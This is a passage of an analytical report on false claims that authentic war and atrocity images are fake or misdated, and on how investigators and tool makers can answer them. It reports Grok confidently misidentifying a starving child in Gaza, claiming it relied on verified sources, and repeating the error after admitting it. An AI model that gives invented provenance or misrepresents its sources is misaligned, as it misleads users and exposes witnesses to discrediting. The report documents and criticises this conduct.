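In August 2025, Grok made an error that favoured the other side of the same conflict. On 2 August, Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, had photographed Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. When users asked Grok about the picture, it identified the child as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old girl in Yemen, and dated the photograph to October 2018.

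Amal Hussain was a real child whose photograph had become a symbol of the famine in Yemen. This made the answer more convincing than a vague reply that the picture was "old" would have been. A user who searched for her name would have found a real picture of a starving girl and reports of the famine. They would have had to compare the two photographs to discover the mistake.

People on X used the answer to accuse Aymeric Caron, a left-wing French member of parliament who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation. When users challenged Grok, it first replied that it relied on verified sources. It later acknowledged the error, but the next day it again answered that the photograph was from Yemen. Correcting a chatbot in one conversation does not change its answers in others. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the photograph in Yemen.

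AFP could correct the claim from its own records without needing a forensic test, because it knew the photographer, the date, the place and the names of the child and her mother. If a Gaza City resident had taken the same picture on a phone and posted it anonymously, they could have offered much less evidence in reply, and trying might have put them in danger.

### Saeed Ismail and other disputed images

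People, as well as pictures, can be wrongly called AI-generated. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family. Alimardani and Rigot describe how accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English text on his blanket was garbled. Image generators often produced text like that, but so do textile factories that use English words as decoration. Ismail spent hours insisting that he was real, and the technology site Gizmodo reported in 2025 that he existed.

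Ismail's accusers relied on the rule of thumb that misspelled text is a sign of AI. People in the test of evidence photographs made the same kind of error when they rejected real receipts because of creases. Researchers can at least test how often a detector rejects real photographs, but nobody can measure the error rate of a crowd that picks its own signs of AI for each one.

People can also add false signs of AI to a real photograph. In April 2024, unknown people altered a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza so that he appeared to have a third leg. People shared the altered version as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Tal Hagin, an open-source investigator, traced the original, but the altered copy stayed online. A detector would have been right to flag the copy, but people could still have used its verdict to discredit the real photograph.

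In May 2025, critics of Israel on social media claimed that an authentic video was AI-generated. It showed people queuing and cheering at a food distribution site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid operation backed by the United States and Israel. Farid found no sign that AI had generated it. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the footage was real but its message was deceptive, because it suggested that Palestinians welcomed the operation, when people were being killed at its sites. Calling the video AI-generated was a poor way to oppose it, because the claim failed under expert examination and didn't address the misleading message.

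### From a wrong answer to a denial

These cases suggest how an error can help someone deny a crime, although no single case documents every step. First, the tool gives a confident answer where "I can't tell" would have been right. Grok's reply about the girl in Gaza contained a name, an age and a date, so it read like the result of research.

A screenshot then removes the context that might cast doubt on the answer. The image of AI or Not's result didn't include an error rate. A screenshot of a chat can leave out the wording of the question, and it won't show whether the chatbot gave someone else a different answer minutes earlier. The screenshot also stays the same even if the tool later changes its answer or disappears.

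Someone who wants the verdict to be true repeats it to a large audience. This person may sincerely believe it and, as Jha's posts show, doesn't have to be a party to the war. Repetition also favors errors. If a hundred people ask a chatbot about a real photograph and five get a wrong answer, people who want to dismiss the photograph have reason to post only those five.

The correction comes later because a chatbot answers in seconds, whereas an investigator has to find the earliest copy, compare it with satellite images and write up the result. This took days for Minab, and the BBC's investigation of the killings in Cameroon took three months.

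| Item | Source of the false claim | Who used or repeated it | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab graves, "from another country" | Gemini and Grok; Jha's source is unknown | Jha, to more than 600,000 views | A match with satellite images of the cemetery |
| Minab graves, "AI-generated" | Some Iranian opposition accounts abroad | The same accounts | Later verification of the photograph |
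| Minab school video, "from Peshawar" | A viral post on X; Grok made the same error | Users of X | DW's comparison with footage from 2014 |
| Burned body in Israel | AI or Not | Hinkle, to millions of people | Farid's examination |
| Starving girl in Gaza | Grok | Users of X who accused Caron | AFP's records |
| Saeed Ismail | A rule of thumb about garbled text | Accounts on Bluesky | Ismail himself and Gizmodo's report |

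Alimardani and Rigot argue that a lie of this kind can succeed even if verification disproves it, because it only needs to create "an interval of doubt". By the time a correction appears, the initial disbelief has spread and people may have made up their minds about the event. The views on Jha's post show that many people could see the claim before Alt News corrected it, but they don't measure how many believed it or still did a month later. The two researchers give well-chosen examples but don't measure how long doubt lasts.

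Their account of earlier wars does support the more modest claim that denial has become easier. During the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, from 2020 to 2022, the state cut off communications, which kept evidence from getting out. Today anyone with a social media account can cast doubt on a picture after it has got out. Governments still try to stop evidence from getting out, too. During Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, guards searched phones at checkpoints and detained people who had footage of the protests. Contacts in Shiraz sent WITNESS photographs that showed only blood on the pavement, because raising the phone would have been too dangerous.

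The false debunking at Minab was comparatively easy to correct because the cemetery was outdoors and recognisable from above, and several photographs of it existed. A picture of blood on a pavement has no ridge line or row of graves to match. If a chatbot wrongly assigned such a picture to another country, investigators might never be able to prove the error without finding the photographer.

A correct debunk can also do damage. In April 2026, Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator, posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as a picture of the January killings. Fact-checkers exposed it. According to Alimardani and Rigot, this gave the Iranian government a fake to point to when it argued that all documentation of the killings was suspect. Fact-checkers cannot avoid this by staying silent about fakes, but when they expose one, they can state in the same sentence that the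 killings are well documented.

### The liar's dividend

The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in a 2018 paper, published the next year as *Deep Fakes*. They expected deepfakes to harm people by showing them saying things they never said, but also to help people caught in genuine recordings, who could dismiss the recordings as fake.

Chesney and Citron pointed out that this benefit grows as the public learns about deepfakes. A campaign that teaches people to be suspicious of video may protect them from fakes while making them easier to mislead about real recordings. The liar often only has to make people unsure whether a recording is real, and doesn't need to make a fake or persuade them that the recording is one.

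A false debunk also does more damage when viewers already think fakes are common, because a detector flag is then more likely to convince them.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2025). Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians. They then saw hypothetical responses in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation, apologized or stayed silent. The researchers compared participants' support for the politician across these responses.

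They tested two ways in which a false claim might work. The politician could create uncertainty by saying that nobody can tell what is true any more, or rally supporters by presenting the story as an attack from opponents. Both approaches raised support for the politician, including among people outside the politician's own party. The false claims also worked better than silence or an apology.

These benefits appeared when participants read about the scandal, but the same claims had little or no effect when participants saw video of it. The researchers also found no fall in general trust in the media, which suggests that a single false claim doesn't make people disbelieve everything.

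The video result is encouraging for people who film atrocities, because it suggests that footage may be harder to dismiss than a written report of the same event, at least when the only objection is a politician's word. It is also a reason to protect authentic footage from false debunks. A viewer who believes that a tool has found the video to be fake may no longer treat it as video evidence at all, but this is a guess, since the experiments did not test what happens when a detector or chatbot seems to support the politician.

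The results may not carry over well to a massacre for other reasons too. The participants were American, and the scandals concerned politicians' conduct rather than mass killing in a distant country. Viewers can often recognise a famous politician's face and voice, but they wouldn't recognise a soldier or a street in Minab. The experiments also predate tools like Sora that made realistic AI video easy to produce, so people may now be readier to believe that a video is fake. Finally, the experiments did not settle how people respond to still photographs, the subject of Trump's remark and of most of the false debunks described above.

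### Effects on legal findings

Nobody has shown how often a false debunk has changed a legal finding. None of the false debunks described above is known to have led a court to reject authentic evidence. Judges at the ICC and the European Court of Human Rights have dismissed unsupported claims of fakery, which gives some reason for confidence. New York's highest court rejected the videos in *Matter of M.S.*, but an AI tool's verdict did not decide that case.

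The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because investigators may drop a recording before any judge sees it. A prosecutor deciding which of two massacres to prosecute may choose the one with undisputed pictures. A witness who has seen strangers call Saeed Ismail a computer program may decide not to publish a recording. None of these decisions would appear in a court judgment, and the people who made them might not remember that an AI verdict was the reason.

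To measure the effect, researchers would need to follow recordings from collection onward and note which ones investigators dropped, and why. An archive could begin by rechecking a random sample of the files it rejected after an AI verdict. This would give an estimate of how many authentic recordings it had wrongly rejected, but not whether any of them would have changed the outcome of a case.

In the Minab case, the US military's investigators could check their forces' targeting records, so doubts about photographs on social media could hardly have misled them. Outside investigators cannot see those records, and by mid-July the administration had still not released the military's findings. Until it does, outside investigators have to rely much more heavily on the images of the school, the missiles and the graves.

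## Answering a false debunk

When a verdict that an authentic recording is fake starts to spread, usually no judge decides who must prove what. Draft Rule 901(c) would make a challenger in court produce evidence of fabrication first, but nobody on social media has to. A public reply can draw attention to a claim that few people have seen. The investigator who holds the recording should therefore save and check every such claim, but reply publicly only if the claim is spreading or has reached someone who may act on it, such as an editor or a prosecutor.

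### Save the claim and find the file behind it

The investigator starts by saving the post that contains the verdict, with its URL, time, account and view count. The tool's exact output is more useful than the post's summary of it. Whoever ran the test may be willing to share the full prompt, a link to the result and the uploaded file, which would supply part of the record an examiner would have kept.

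The next step is to find out which copy the tool analysed. On 9 March 2026, The New York Times published a photograph of a crowd in Tehran after the announcement of Iran's new supreme leader. The same day, an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute posted a thread calling the picture "fabricated", which got more than 600,000 views. Its evidence included error level analysis, which resaves a picture as a JPEG and maps how much each area changes. But *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, complete with the app's interface. Screenshots have their own compression traces, so the result was not evidence about the newspaper's original file. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* reports that the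 newspaper publicly defended the picture two days after publishing it.

Ordinary edits to a video can also mislead a detector. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a video used as evidence against protesters in Georgia. A detector flagged it as AI, but forensic experts found that it did so because somebody had blurred parts of the picture and drawn a red circle around a key area.

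An investigator can check a flag by running the same version of the detection tool on the accuser's copy and on the earliest available copy. If the tool flags only the accuser's copy, screenshotting or editing probably caused the flag. If it flags both, the investigator has to take the result more seriously and look up the tool's error rates for similar files.

A false debunk may not be based on a real test. After a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March 2026, an X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmaps" of press photographs from the scene, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that the photographs were very likely all AI-generated. Two specialists told anlen and Alimardani that the heatmaps did not look like the output of a real detector, and one believed that AI had generated the heatmaps. The investigator can ask which program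 produced a heatmap and try to reproduce it. If nobody will name the program, the reply should say so.

### Check whether the claim is right

An investigator who has already vouched for a recording has a reason to want the debunk to be wrong, so a colleague who did not work on the original verification should do the recheck. Before starting, the colleague should write down what would show the recording to be fake, such as a copy from before the claimed date or a building in the footage that did not yet exist on that date.

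After Israel struck Evin prison in Tehran in June 2025, the Israeli foreign minister shared a video that seemed to show a clean, precise hit on the entrance, and reputable news organisations reported it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the video contained still images of the prison gates from a 2021 article, possibly manipulated with AI tools. The strike was real, and it killed people near the prison and visiting family members. But anyone who defended the video because the strike had happened would probably have been wrong about the video.

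The recheck should use evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed tool. In March 2026, Grok repeatedly labelled a real photograph of a fire in Glasgow as AI-generated in replies to users, and it wrongly identified a video of the same fire as footage from Tel Aviv. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes how the charity traced the photograph to a street near Glasgow Central Station and compared it with other pictures of the scene. The charity also matched the video to footage that the BBC had used.

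A second photographer recorded the same scene at Niloofar Square seconds later from a different position. This was good evidence that the scene was real, but both photographers supplied the same agency, so a sceptic could still ask for confirmation from outside it. The first photographer, Erfan Kouchari, posted his original and edited pictures side by side. The edited version is heavily processed, but the same three people appear in identical positions in both. An investigator should acknowledge such editing and explain why it does not change what the picture shows.

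### Publish the reasons without exposing the source

A good reply gives readers evidence they can check, such as a link to a public copy of the recording, a list of matching landmarks and the dates of the satellite images. It should open with what the recording shows and how investigators know this, and mention the false verdict afterwards. *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), similarly advises that stories about fake audio put verified material first and, if possible, in the headline.

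Kouchari could show his originals because he was a named press photographer. Someone who filmed soldiers from a bedroom window may not be able to. Even publishing a geolocation can be dangerous, because readers can use the landmarks to work out which window it was. A second organisation could instead repeat the check in private and publish only its conclusion and general method. Readers would have to trust that organisation, which is a weakness, but it is better than endangering the witness. If the recording came from a capture app, the second organisation could also examine the app's record without publishing it.

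### Ask for a correction and see whether it lasts

The investigator should send the tool's maker the file, the wrong output and the evidence against it, unless sharing the file would put someone at risk. The investigator should also ask the platform to attach a correction to the post that spread the verdict. Full Fact asked xAI, the company behind Grok, for comment on the Glasgow errors. Grok generated an apology and an admission that it had misidentified the video, but a chatbot's apology is only another generated answer. In less than two days, Grok contradicted its own admission that it had been wrong about the starving girl in Gaza.

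To find out whether a correction has lasted, the investigator can ask the chatbot the same question in new chats a day, a week and a month later. The checks should cover the languages in which the claim spread, and include both the original file and the screenshot people are sharing. If investigators save every answer, they can report, for example, that the chatbot was right in 18 of 20 later chats, which is more informative than saying the company "fixed" the problem.

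### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

Outside specialists help most when the dispute is about the file itself and the investigators have exhausted their own checks, for example with a voice recording or a video with no landmarks. They can also help when tools disagree or when the public distrusts the organisation that holds the recording. If the dispute is about where or when someone filmed, a geolocation expert is usually a better choice.

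WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to connect journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups with forensic experts. The experts who explained the red circle in the Georgian video belong to it. In 2024, its manager, shirin anlen, told GIJN that it had 15 teams with about 40 experts from research and business. Some specialise in video, images or audio, and others know the local context. The force has limited capacity and mainly helps local journalists and fact-checkers who lack detection tools.

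A group applies through an online form. WITNESS selects cases that could have a serious impact and passes them to the specialists. It then rewrites their findings, including the limits of the methods, in plain language, and the group decides what to publish.

Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) gives the most detailed account of a case. In April 2023, a political opponent released two recordings in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to criticise his own party. Thiagarajan called the first "machine-generated". Three teams independently analysed both clips. A team from the University of Naples Federico II compared them with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's real speech, while the companies DeepMedia and Reality Defender combined their own detectors with human judgment.

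All three teams judged the clearer, 56-second clip authentic. They disagreed about the noisy, 26-second first clip. Reality Defender thought it very likely fake, DeepMedia reached no conclusion, and the Naples team found that it matched Thiagarajan's voice at first but less well later, possibly because of the noise. The published disagreement showed that the first clip was still in doubt.

The Force has also examined atrocity footage. In July 2024, a video of men in Burkinabè army uniforms cutting open a dead body appeared online. The Force found "no significant evidence of AI manipulation", according to Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso* (2024). Human Rights Watch also compared the men's equipment with a state television video, consulted a forensic physician and interviewed five people with knowledge of the incident. It said it could not independently establish where or when the video was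 filmed.

This is one of the few published cases that give any idea of how long an analysis takes. Human Rights Watch found no copy online from before 23 July and published its findings on 26 July, so the Force probably took three days at most, unless Human Rights Watch had received the file earlier. A group facing a deadline should ask how long its own case is likely to take.

The specialists can't always give an answer. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that in 36% of the Force's cases, even advanced detectors gave no reliable result. In a third of the cases, the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata and tracing accounts. These figures come from a small number of cases. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* mentions just over 40, and only 31% of the Force's cases were videos, which would be about a dozen.

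Proving that something is authentic is especially difficult. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. The Force's experts concluded that the video was real, but Anlen and Wojciak report that the experts had trouble producing evidence of this, because signs of manipulation are easier to point to than their absence. WITNESS's *Submission to the Oversight Board* (2025) estimates that people had publicly dismissed about a third of the genuine videos in the Force's recent cases as AI-generated. That share doesn't apply to genuine videos in general, since people send the Force recordings that are already under suspicion.

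When a human rights group submitted an extremely graphic recording, some of the experts chose not to watch it and relied only on their tools. The tools gave matching results, but different detectors can make the same errors, so at least one person prepared for such material should watch the recording before anyone publishes a conclusion.

### Do corrections restore belief?

It is much less clear whether a good reply makes people believe the recording again. Kouchari's side-by-side comparison got 615 likes before he deleted it, and anlen and Alimardani conclude that the false analysis of the Tehran crowd reached far more people than any correction and had already taken hold among Iranians abroad. Their conclusion is plausible, but likes and views don't measure what people believed before or after seeing a reply.

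The survey experiments on the liar's dividend don't show whether correcting a false debunk changes people's minds, because they tested politicians' denials, not corrections of a tool's verdict. In DFRLab's study of Grok, a user-written correction led the chatbot to give better answers about a fake video, which is a good reason to publish corrections where chatbots can find them. The study doesn't show that people who had seen the earlier answers changed their minds.

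Warning people in advance that "anything could be AI" might make them doubt authentic footage too, as some training in spotting fakes has done. A narrower warning seems safer. When an archive publishes a video that someone is likely to dispute, it could explain how it verified the video and warn that detectors often misjudge compressed copies.

An experiment could test this. Researchers would show every participant an authentic video and a screenshot of an AI verdict falsely calling it fake. They would randomly assign participants to get no reply, a plain statement that the video is authentic, a reply with matching satellite images, or a narrow warning before seeing the verdict. Everyone would also judge a fake video, to check that the replies don't just make people believe everything. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who believe the authentic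 video, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group. They should ask again a week later, because the effect might fade.

Until someone runs such a test, investigators should not promise that a correction will restore public trust. The correction is still worth publishing, because an editor, prosecutor or judge may later need to know why the verdict was wrong.

### What tool makers could do

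Tool makers could prevent some false debunks from spreading. A chatbot that has not run a forensic test should not declare a picture real or AI-generated. It could reply that it has not tested the file and that the lack of a test is no reason to think the picture is fake. It could still search for earlier copies and fact-checks, but it should cite a source only after opening the page and confirming that it shows the same picture.

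Detectors do run a test, so their makers' main duty is to explain its limits. Anlen and Wojciak recommend that makers avoid bare labels such as "real" and "fake", explain how a recording's poor quality may affect the result, and identify the part of the recording that caused a flag. They also want makers to withdraw tools they no longer update. Since people share results as screenshots, makers should show the error rates, the tool's version and a link to the stored result next to the verdict.

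Makers of detection tools may object that such openness helps forgers. Anlen and Wojciak accept that publishing exact training data and detection methods can help people evade a tool, and they recommend publishing only general information about both. Publishing error rates for compressed night videos would help forgers little.

To investigate mistakes, a company needs a log of the tool's version, the prompt, the output and the file's hash. It shouldn't keep the recording without permission, because a leak could expose a witness. Even the log needs protection and a deletion date. The company should have a staffed channel for human rights cases, with a deadline for replying and a public list of corrections. A correction should cover other copies of the same recording and future chats, not only the chat where someone complained.

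A government could abuse this channel by asking a company to label genuine footage fake. The company should require evidence from whoever asks, publish its reasons where this is safe, and let the other side respond. In most cases it should only withdraw the faulty verdict, without certifying that the recording is authentic.

### Does refusing to answer leave people with rumour?

The best objection to these proposals is that people who get no verdict from a chatbot will look for one elsewhere. Someone who sees a video of a massacre wants to know at once whether it is real, and may turn to a partisan account that always gives a confident answer. Chatbots are often right, and a blanket refusal to judge could keep people from seeing an existing fact-check. People could also share a screenshot of "I can't tell" as proof that the video is suspect.

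These are good arguments against a chatbot that refuses to discuss the video, but they are weaker against one that withholds only its own verdict and passes on what others have established. If a reliable investigation has confirmed the video, the chatbot should say so and link to the investigation. If nobody has checked the video, any verdict from the chatbot would be a guess, and users may trust it more than a stranger's guess because it comes from an AI tool.

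Nobody has measured whether withholding verdicts would leave people better informed overall. Caution still seems right for unverified atrocity footage, because the witnesses harmed by a false debunk may be unable to reply safely. A detector with known error rates on similar footage can still give a verdict, as long as it reports those rates.

### A model statement

Human Rights Watch reported the Force's finding separately from what it could not establish about the place and date. A statement answering a false debunk can do the same. All details in this example are invented.

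> The video shows soldiers shooting at least six prisoners beside a canal, and the mission concludes that it is authentic. Two analysts who had not worked on the video before matched the canal, a bridge and a water tower to satellite images. A second person filmed the same shooting from the opposite bank. Independent forensic examiners inspected the earliest available file and found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. On 4 May, an account on X claimed that the video was fake and published a detector score of 0.91, above the tool's threshold of 0.80. The account had tested a screen recording with a caption across it. The mission ran the same version of the detector on both copies. The screen recording again scored 0.91, and the earliest copy scored 0.34. The lower score does not by itself prove that the video is authentic. The shooting took place between 11 and 19 April, but the mission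 does not know the exact day. It has not identified the soldiers or established who gave the order. The mission is withholding the original file and the exact filming position because they could reveal who recorded the video. The forensic examiners have seen both. The mission wrote to the detector's maker and to X on 6 May, and neither had replied by 20 May. The mission will revise this statement if new evidence changes its findings.
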